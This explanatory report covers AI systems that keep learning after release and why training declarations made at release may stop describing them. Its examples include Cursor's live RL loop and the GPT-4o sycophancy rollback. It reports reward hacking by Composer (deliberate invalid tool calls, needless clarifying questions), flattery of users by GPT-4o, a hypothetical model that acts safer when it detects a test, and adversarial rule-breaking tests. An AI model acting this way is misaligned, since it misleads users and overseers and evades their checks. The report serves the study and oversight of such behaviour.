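# AI systems that keep learning after release, and what training declarations can say about them

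## What a training declaration covers and what it assumes

A training declaration is a statement that a developer gives to an outside body, such as a regulator, before releasing an AI system. It describes the data, methods, rewards and computing power used to train the system. It is meant to support the claim that the system is a tool, which does a bounded piece of work when asked, and not an autonomous agent, which pursues goals over many steps by itself. The idea draws on several proposals. No law in force appears to require a statement for this purpose, though some existing documentation duties overlap with it.

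Some AI systems keep changing after release because of how they are used. They save notes about a user, write themselves instructions for recurring jobs or, more rarely, adjust the numbers inside their neural networks. Learning after release means any change in a system's behaviour that results from its experience in use and outlasts the session. A declaration that was accurate at release may therefore no longer describe the system people are using some months later.

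### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside the network that determine those probabilities. Pre-training gives them their first useful values. The developer runs a very large body of text through the network, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, which is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. After many repetitions, the model continues text fluently but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

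Fine-tuning continues training in the same way on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. A human rater or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. In agentic reinforcement learning, each attempt is a task of many steps, in which the model opens files, runs code, reads the error message and tries again. The reward depends on the outcome, such as whether the finished program passes its tests. Post-training is the common name for everything that follows pre-training.

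A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment. The developer picks one for release, and running it to produce output is called inference. Ordinary inference does not change the weights. At any one time, the model can take into account only the text in its context window, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents someone has added. A harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and calls the model in a loop. The same checkpoint can behave very differently in a plain chat page and in a harness that gives it access to a command line and calls it hundreds of times.

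### Why some proposals separate tools from agents

The case for treating agents more strictly rests on the risk of losing control of them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect many harms from AI as an increasingly capable tool, but think humanity could probably survive those. They see a graver risk in systems that do not remain passive tools and become able to disempower people permanently. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) names reinforcement-learning agents and long-term planning agents as systems that could acquire incentives to deceive people and undermine their control. It advises great caution, and cites a warning by Cohen and colleagues that developers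 should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable planning agents.

Other researchers have sketched what a powerful system on the permitted side of the line might look like. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that generates hypotheses about the world and computes the probability of answers to questions. It has no persistent goals and takes no actions beyond that computation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the objection that any competitive system has to search, run code and query databases. It proposes separating the predictor from the scaffold, or harness, that acts. The scaffold may use tools under audited criteria, as long as the results reach the predictor only as information relevant to the current query and tool use never trains the predictor to steer the world. That last condition restricts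 training, and a system that learns from its own tool calls could break it after release.

Some open-source software projects already draw a similar line. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of the rules that popular projects set for contributors, found that projects may welcome AI assistance but still forbid autonomous agents; the maintainers of the Python library Requests allow "absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools". At least one project had dropped a ban on AI-generated contributions and added guidance for coding agents. These rules govern how people use a system, whereas a training declaration covers how the developer made it, which is harder for an outsider to see.

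One reason to examine training as well as the finished model, according to Scher and colleagues, is that training configures hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and human observers cannot read a system's goals from them. Tests help, but they sample only some situations. A training record can at least show whether the developer rewarded long chains of independent action. This approach assumes that agentic reinforcement learning is a main source of agency. The assumption is plausible, since rewarding the final outcome strengthens whatever helped to reach it, including persistence and workarounds that nobody specified. But it is an inference from how the training works, and the proposals give no figure for how much agency such training adds. The harness also contributes to agency, so a clean training record cannot show by itself that a system is not agentic.

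### What a declaration would list, and what the law requires

For each system a declaration would identify the released checkpoint and set out four things:

- the data, with its sources and any use of conversations with earlier models;
- the methods, stage by stage, from pre-training through each kind of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning;
- the rewards: what earned them, on tasks of what length, and with which tools;
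- the computing power, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training.

The rewards used in training matter most for the claim that a system is a tool. Two developers could report similar data and computing power even if one rewarded its system for single answers and the other for hours of unsupervised work.

The closest model for such a document is Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, a state would have to report all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total computation, to an international technical body. Inspectors from the United States and China would approve the run in writing after checking that the code used only methods on an agreed whitelist. The technical body could demand checkpoints, and it would approve in advance a set of small changes the developer might make during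 training. This last provision is an early form of a change plan, which is approved in advance and sets out which later changes are allowed, how each is tested, and what requires a new declaration. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, not to sort tools from agents, and it uses computing power as a proxy for capability because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance with a halt of this kind but leaves open which research the halt should cover.

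Among laws in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a training declaration. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation of training and testing, and to give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XI, in the version that the Council of the EU issued in 2024, sets the minimum contents: training methods and techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model "is designed to optimise for", the origin and curation of the data, and the computation used. The phrase about optimisation comes close to covering rewards.

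The EU's voluntary code of practice turns these duties into a standard form. The Decoder reports that the form covers training methods, data sources and energy use, and the copy that the vendor Dastra reproduces has a field for the main steps or stages of training. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, they must report in that summary any training data that came from users' interactions with the model, which is relevant to systems that learn from use. Providers hand over the full documentation only when an authority requests it. Neither Article 53 nor Annex XI requires them to claim that the model is a tool. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their models carry systemic risk.

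American law is further from the idea. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to verify their claims. A separate Californian law covers only training data. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) counts 12 categories of disclosure, which also apply to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify a model.

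New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ operations that define such a model (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Congress had passed none of the competing federal bills by late November 2026 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). Two other proposals from that autumn also have no legal force. Under a framework from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill would require risk testing, safety plans and public reports on new models (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

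### The assumption that the model stays frozen

All of these documents describe a model at a point in time. Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) summarizes the usual life of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the developer fixes the weights before testing, evaluators examine the same model that users get. Developers do collect feedback and train new versions, but they do so separately, and each new version can go through evaluation before it replaces the old one. A declaration also depends on the freeze, since it gives the history of one checkpoint and is informative about a product only while the product still runs that checkpoint. Outsiders already take it largely on trust that the product does, since, as Barez notes, developers disclose little about when they update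 their models.

To illustrate what happens without the freeze, he imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. Some users then object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the update rule (the fixed procedure that turns experience into a change of weights, store or harness) favours whatever satisfies users, CodeBot will gradually refuse less, even if nobody attacks it and the developer never decides that it should. It may also pick up exploitation techniques from legitimate conversations about vulnerabilities. In a third scenario, it learns to recognise the style of a test and behaves more cautiously there than in ordinary use, so repeating the original tests would make it seem safer than it is.

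Learning after release undermines other safeguards as well as the evaluation. Version numbers no longer mark clear boundaries, because the model changes over a million interactions without a new release. After an accident, investigators have to separate the effects of the original training from those of later learning. A training declaration becomes incomplete, because it does not list the training the system has undergone since. It also no longer supports the inference that a system with this history is unlikely to act as an agent, even if every line of the declaration remains true.

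CodeBot is a thought experiment, and Barez wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still some way off. Some evidence supports the underlying worry, but it comes from one-off training by developers and researchers, not from learning in use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, including Barez, cites a case in which rewards for a "nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. It also cites experiments in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of misbehaviour led to misbehaviour in much broader settings.

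### Four levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its internal state z, which includes the weights, the conversation so far and any stored memories. The system's answer to an input x is a random draw from a distribution p(· | z, x). After each exchange, an update rule computes a new z from the input, the answer and any feedback. In a frozen system z never changes, so the distribution of answers depends on x alone. The other levels differ in which part of z can change.

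| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Everyday example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A translation page that treats every sentence as a new request | The picture behind most testing |
| In-context | The context window | Until the session ends | A chatbot that sticks to the tone a user asked for ten messages earlier | Wide use |
| Storage-based | An external store: files, databases or notes outside the weights that the system writes and later reads back | Across sessions | A chatbot that remembers in May an allergy mentioned in March | Wide use |
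| Parameter-based | The weights or other parameters | Across sessions | A coding assistant that stops suggesting a function after many users have rejected it | Mostly research |

Products can combine these levels, and stored information or weight updates may apply to one user or to all users. The taxonomy leaves out new versions from the developer and one-off fine-tuning by a customer, because neither is a continuous, automatic response to experience. In-context learning does not count as learning after release, as defined above, because what the system learns is lost when the session closes.

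The two accounts use "frozen" differently. Barez considers a chatbot with memory frozen because its weights do not change. He excludes memory and document retrieval from continual learning because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues count memory as learning because it changes what the system does next time. The broader definition is the safer starting point for judging a declaration, since a stored instruction to finish yesterday's job without asking can alter a system's behaviour without changing its weights.

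Changing a model's weights while it is in use was still mainly a research topic in May 2026, and that autumn's news changed this only slightly. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells automatic retraining of open models on feedback from customers' own applications, and that the code editor Cursor trains on live use. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, the model withdrew its edit in five of eight reported sessions, three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The procedure needed one graphics chip for a few hours. The reporting threshold in Scher and colleagues' treaty corresponds to about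 a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a duty based on computing power alone would miss a change of this size.

### Agency, capability and safety

To say whether learning has turned a tool into something more like an agent, an assessor needs a definition of agency that yields numbers. Agency here means how far a system pursues goals over many steps by itself, and it has four measurable parts:

- length of task: how long a job the system completes without help, expressed in the time a skilled person would need;
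- choice of sub-goals: how many of the intermediate aims came from the system and not from the user's instructions;
- persistence: how long it continues after an obstacle, a refusal of access or an instruction to stop;
- unrequested action: how often it does something with outside effects that nobody asked for.

The assessor measures these on the baseline, the version that the declaration describes, and again on the current system. The difference between the two is the drift. The system needs to have the same tools and permissions in both measurements, because a system that has just gained access to email will send more email even if it has learned nothing. Pacchiardi and colleagues class tools and permissions as affordances, separate from the system's traits.

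*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats agency as resting on several pillars and argues that removing any one eliminates it. This framing suits a designer who wants to rule agency out from the start, but it is less useful to someone who monitors a product month by month and needs to catch a gradual rise in persistence.

Capability is what a system can do, and it can rise while agency stays the same. The self-editing model got better at mathematics, but that isn't evidence that it had begun to choose its own aims. Agency can also increase without any new skill, as when a system starts to retry failed jobs overnight. Long tasks require both competence and persistence, so an increase in task length is by itself weak evidence that a system has become more agentic. The AI Act doesn't separate capability from agency. Its criteria for identifying models with systemic risk list "level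 of autonomy" in the same item as benchmark results and access to tools.

Safety, the degree to which a system avoids causing harm, also varies separately. CodeBot's falling refusal rate would make it more dangerous, but it would still be a tool because it would answer one question at a time. A training declaration about agency would not reveal this change. A system might also become more persistent while still refusing everything it refused before, and an ordinary safety test could miss that.

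## Updates to the weights of a model in use

Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor, is probably the best-documented product whose weights have changed because people used it. A programmer describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor trained Composer on this use. The method, online reinforcement learning, adjusts the weights of a system in use with rewards computed from its live interactions.

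### Cursor's five-hour loop

Each cycle runs as follows:

1. Cursor serves one checkpoint to its users.
2. The editor records how they respond to the model's work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Data pipelines convert the responses into rewards.
4. The training system calculates from the rewards how to change all the model's weights, and changes them.
5. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
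6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the next cycle begins.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day and, at full pace, more than 100 in a month. Jackson and colleagues don't say how much computing power a cycle uses, but the total grows with each one.

Developers of coding models normally do this kind of training before release, in simulated environments. A simulation can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but the person directing the work is much harder to simulate. Training on live use avoids this problem. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that a system which still receives a reward signal after release should keep learning from it, because the world around it keeps changing, partly through the system's own actions. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft,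 whose algorithm for matching drivers to riders began learning from live results in 2021. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. The new system brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year, but its developers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they tested it extensively before the global launch.

A declaration made at release would miss most of what happens when a model keeps learning from its users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training, continued pre-training and then large-scale reinforcement learning. A declaration listing both would cover the training of the released checkpoint. If Cursor then updated the model using rewards computed from users' interactions, the declaration would leave out those interactions, the rewards and every later checkpoint.

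Cursor's first public account of Composer 2 also did not mention that the model's training before release started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users discovered this, and a co-founder of Cursor called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). About a quarter of the computing power used for the finished model went into the Kimi base.

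### The update as a formula

Jackson and colleagues publish no formula for Composer. Cursor had earlier used the same approach on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the programmer's next edit, and Behdin and colleagues describe Tab's training as a policy-gradient method. Its aim is to raise the average reward of the suggestions that the current model makes. In its simplest form, one update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α · (1/N) · Σᵢ R(sᵢ, aᵢ) · ∇ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θₖ)

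where:

- θₖ stands for the weights of the checkpoint in use, and θₖ₊₁ for the weights after the update;
- sᵢ is the situation in interaction number i, such as the code on the screen and the user's request;
- aᵢ is what the model did in that situation;
- R(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward, a number computed from the user's response;
- p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θₖ) is the probability that the model with weights θₖ gave to that action;
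- ∇ log p is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the logarithm of this probability fastest;
- N is the number of interactions in the batch, and Σᵢ adds up their contributions;
- α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

If an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one −1, each update adjusts the weights to make an accepted suggestion more probable in similar situations, or a rejected one less probable. Most of these updates are partly accidental, since a user may reject a good suggestion because the phone rang. Averaging over many interactions cancels much of this noise, and Jackson and colleagues confirm that the method needs large batches to make progress.

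The formula assumes that the model with weights θₖ produced the actions in the batch. Training on such data is called on-policy. Suppose a checkpoint solves a problem by method A half the time and by method B half the time, and after an update it chooses A in 90% of cases. The old records contain A and B equally often, so their average shows how to improve the previous checkpoint. They also contain no user reactions to habits that appeared only with the update. Jackson and colleagues add that training on old data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Speed therefore matters a lot to Cursor. For Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day, deploying a checkpoint and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

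A much smaller team can build the same system. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Tab's method. A modified editor plug-in reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses the Tab key, and as rejected if the user types something else or 10 seconds pass. The developers didn't have enough real users to test it, so they had another AI model judge the suggestions. On a scale of 0 to 10, the average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a 32-billion-weight model from the same family without this training. These scores show that the update works with a consistent judge, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do with real programmers.

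### Results and reward hacks

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares outcomes between users given different versions. Edits by the model that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The results suggest a modestly better product but are weak evidence about agency, since an edit can persist because it was good or because the model attempted only safe edits.

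Cursor also encountered reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. One case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. If Composer attempted a difficult task and failed, it received a negative reward, which made that kind of attempt less likely. If it made an invalid call on the same task, it received no penalty. Composer therefore began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

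In the other, less obvious case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, Composer could always benefit from asking more. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. They write that the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen steeply.

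In this second case, the live reward made Composer less agentic, so it did less by itself and handed more decisions back to the user. Something similar may have happened with Tab, which showed 21% fewer suggestions after its training, while users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users don't ask for Tab's suggestions, so showing fewer meant that the model acted unprompted less often. Whether learning from use increases or decreases agency therefore depends on what earns reward. Cursor's correction to the editing reward presumably pushed Composer back towards acting, and someone with only the original declaration would not have known about either change. Both repairs also changed how Cursor computed the rewards, so even a complete list of rewards made at release would have become inaccurate.

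Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done, and their complaints reveal faults in the reward function. This argument is reasonable for broken tool calls, but weaker for behaviour that users like at the time and regret later, or that affects somebody else. It also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and both hacks arose because it did not.

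### Longer tasks and an uncertain present

When Jackson and colleagues wrote, most interactions with Composer were short, and feedback usually arrived within an hour of a suggested edit. They expected later agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often, which would make feedback rarer but clearer because the user would judge a finished piece of work.

That arrangement would closely resemble agentic reinforcement learning, with the user's judgment of the result as the reward. If the user was pleased with three hours of work, the update would also reinforce retries and workarounds that the user might never have seen. Unlike in training before release, the model would be working with real files and accounts. A developer could truthfully declare that it had trained a model only on short tasks, and updates after release could still train the model on long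 ones.

Training before release has already shifted towards long tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, specifically for long-running tasks, and warned that training on synthetic tasks had made reward hacking more common. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a longer reinforcement learning run weighted towards problems that take many hours.

It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026, and on 30 November the product was renamed Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Earlier in November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok among its models and did not mention Composer or real-time reinforcement learning. Neither company appears to have announced that the loop has ended or that it now updates Grok.

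Data from use can still affect weights more slowly, when developers train a new model on it. Cursor states that the training data for Grok 4.5, which it developed jointly with SpaceXAI, included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. Each such model is a separate release, so its developer can write a new declaration for it. Writing one for each checkpoint is much less practical when a loop produces a checkpoint every five hours.

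### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

User feedback can also go wrong in an ordinary release, as it did at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

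The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

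This update was a discrete release. OpenAI had gathered the ratings beforehand, then trained and tested a new version, and the weights did not change with each conversation after that. The declaration for the original GPT-4o of 2024 would have left out the added reward, but OpenAI could have written a new one for the update. Even that might not have helped much, because a line stating that user ratings formed one of the rewards would have been accurate but sounded harmless. The trouble came from how strongly that reward counted relative to the others, so a useful declaration would have to state the relative weight of each reward as well as its source.

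The case also weakens the argument that real users expose a bad reward. Users exposed this one only after the model reached the general public. Users in the A/B test had responded favourably to the same behaviour. A fast loop that judged each checkpoint by similar ratings could have made the problem worse with every cycle.

### Learning from what users write next

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train directly on the user's next message, whereas the methods described so far reduce the user's reaction to a number. A model can often correct itself after reading a complaint, and their training changes the weights so that the model would have given the better answer without the complaint.

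The method is a kind of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another. Here the same model plays both parts, hence the name self-distillation. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The training system takes the answer that the model has already given and computes the probability of each token twice, once with only x in view and once with o added. The learning signal for token yᵢ is

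Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

where y₁…yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it in the answer. If the user's message makes a token look more probable in hindsight, A is positive and the update strengthens that token. If it makes the token look less probable, A is negative and the update weakens it.

In an example from the paper, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to the question whether water is wet. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user objects that the answer should have been YES or NO only. The important moment comes just after the model has written "YES". The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic:

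| Next token after "YES" | Probability before the complaint | Probability with the complaint in view | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the answer | 0.25 | 0.94 | +1.32 |
| A comma | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 |

The model wrote a comma, so the signal at this position is −2.64, and the update makes a comma less probable here. The word "YES" would receive a value near zero or slightly above. Equivalently, the training shrinks the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two columns, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence here is about 1.6, and it would reach zero if the model without the complaint behaved exactly like the model with it. An unrelated next message, such as a question about arithmetic, barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

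Kleine Buening and colleagues used self-distillation to train four small open models on about 14,000 logged conversations between real users and older OpenAI models. On AlpacaEval, which tests how often a judge prefers a model's answers, the win rate of Qwen3-8B (8 billion weights) rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's win rate to 18.9%. The logs included many poor answers, which ordinary fine-tuning copies but self-distillation can penalise.

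They also tested updates during use, with AI models simulating the users. When the simulated user preferred short, casual answers, the updated model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. Simulated users are more consistent than people, so adaptation to real users may be slower, but the result suggests that one person's ordinary conversations can noticeably change a model.

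This method has no reward for a declaration to list. A declaration could describe the update rule in advance but would leave out the messages that determined what the model learned, which is a serious gap if it makes a claim about agency. If a user keeps telling a coding agent to stop asking and just finish the job, those messages raise the hindsight probability of continuing without permission, and the updates make doing so a habit. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

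A related difficulty is deciding how widely a lesson should apply. A user who asks for a kitchen analogy in one explanation may not want one in every explanation. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the original model splits each message into parts and sorts them. Requirements that any correct answer would have to meet, such as a factual correction, change the default behaviour. Optional refinements go to a second component, which learns when they apply. Unrelated or ambiguous content produces no update. This could prevent some overgeneralisation, but it also means that the sorting step strongly affects what the system becomes. For such a system, a declaration that described only the training formula would leave out the sorting rules.

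Cursor has used a similar technique before release. When training Composer 2.5, it inserted a short hint where the model had gone wrong and used the model with the hint as the teacher. For example, if the model called a tool that didn't exist, the hint could be a list of the available tools. A developer could record those hints in a declaration, but no one can list in advance the hints that users will supply after release.

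### From written lessons to weights

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate step in which the model writes down what it has learned. The method suits a company that can collect records of use but cannot access the systems where its customers run the model.

In the first stage, the model attempts tasks and records its actions and the text it received in response. It then reads the records in turn and writes general lessons from them, adding each new lesson to the earlier ones. In the second stage, a frozen copy of the model serves as the teacher, with the lessons in its context window. The model in training responds to situations taken from real use without seeing the lessons, and the training reduces the KL divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's. The updated model no longer needs the lessons in its context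 window, because their effect is in its weights. It goes back into use, and the process repeats.

Dong and colleagues tested this on two text-based games: Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. The models had to learn the rules by playing. Each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 game records, depending on the setting. Success on 128 new maps rose over successive rounds, and the models did better after training than they had with the lessons only in the prompt. By the third round, the smallest model's answers in Frozen Lake were roughly 70% of their original length. These games are far simpler than office work, and the published results do not show whether lessons from messy real tasks would be as reliable.

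A declaration made at release would leave out the lessons, even though the model wrote them and they determined its later training. They might include useful facts about a game or, in a work setting, the observation that approval requests slow a job down. Unlike a direct change to the weights, written lessons give an assessor something to inspect, but only if the developer keeps them after the update.

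### Forgetting and continual learning as a service

Training on new material can damage a model's existing knowledge and skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because many skills share the same weights. If a model had a single weight, and one task needed a value near 1 and another a value near 3, training on the second task alone would move the weight towards 3 and make performance on the first worse. A model with billions of weights has more room for both tasks, but the same thing can happen wherever two skills depend on the same weights.

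*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting in a system that offers continual learning as a service. A customer connects an existing agent by changing one line of code. The service answers the agent's requests like any other model provider and trains on the results in the background. It trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies the model's behaviour, and leaves the main weights unchanged. It loads each new version of the adapter into the running system.

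Real interactions happen only once, so the service keeps recent ones in a replay buffer and uses each in several updates. To account for changes in the model since an interaction, the training system multiplies the interaction's contribution by the probability that the current model gives to the old action, divided by the probability under the version that produced it. It also limits this ratio's influence on an update. In tests with one training method, reusing examples for up to 25 updates improved the results, but longer reuse made training unstable.

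In the experiment, Qwen3-8B had 100 conversations in which another model tried to make it break the rules in its instructions. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Fallah and colleagues divided the conversations into five blocks and tested Qwen3-8B on all five after each block. They defined forgetting as the drop from the model's best score on an earlier block to its final score on that block.

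| Method | Success at the end | Forgetting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier examples placed in the context window | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO, a policy-gradient method | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 4.2 |

Updating the weights worked better here than showing the model past examples, and it caused less forgetting. The comparison covers one model and one kind of task, and it measures forgetting only as the loss on earlier blocks of that task, so it would not show whether the adapter had weakened an unrelated skill. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught a model three compatible preferences in sequence. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned new ones.

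Forgetting matters for a training declaration because a model can lose restraint in the same way that it loses skills such as algebra. A developer may have trained a model to ask before deleting files, and later updates on tasks that never involve deletion could weaken that habit, just as self-training can weaken refusals. The declaration would still list the original training correctly, but in the case of CLaaS it would omit the adapter, the interactions in the buffer and the rewards, all of which may belong to a company other than the model's developer. The developer might not know that the later training had happened.

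### Models that train on material they choose or write

Test-time training adjusts a model just before it answers, using the problem itself as training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) tested it on ARC, a set of visual puzzles with a few solved examples each. For each puzzle, the researchers trained a separate adapter on variations of the examples, such as rotations and reflections. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53% on the public validation set, with up to six times the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models. The procedure does not count as learning after release unless the system keeps the adapters after answering, but a declaration that left it out would still mislead readers about what the system does in use.

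*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that lets a model write its own training material. The researchers gave a model a passage, had it write notes on the implications, and fine-tuned it on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewarded the notes that led to better answers after fine-tuning. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about a passage correctly without the passage in its prompt, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Performance on earlier passages declined as the updates accumulated, which is another case of forgetting. A declaration could describe the reinforcement learning that taught the model to write such notes, but it would leave out the notes written after release and the changes they caused.

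*Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues at Google, 2025) treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In the paper's experimental model, Hope, some parts update often and others rarely. In tests on fairly small models, Hope predicted text more accurately than comparable standard models and did better on common-sense questions. If a product worked this way, ordinary use would change some of its parameters by design. A declaration that identified the released checkpoint but not the speeds and rules of change would leave out much of what determines the system's later behaviour.

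### One shared model or separate weights for each user

With a shared model such as Composer, everyone's feedback changes the same weights. The developer serves one version at a time, or a few during an A/B test, and can test each before release. What the model learns from one user can benefit the rest, but a habit that many users reward also reaches people who never wanted it. A small group that gives persistent feedback might change the model for everyone, though large batches dilute its effect.

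A service can limit how far a bad update spreads by keeping the main model frozen and giving each user or company a small adapter, which it can delete if something goes wrong. Jackson and colleagues mention plans to tailor Composer to particular organisations, and in the self-distillation experiments each simulated user had a model that adapted to that user alone. With separate adapters, however, there is no longer one current system to test. A service with 100,000 personal adapters has 100,000 versions, most of them shaped by very little data, and a few could become far more persistent than the rest without this showing in an average over all of them.

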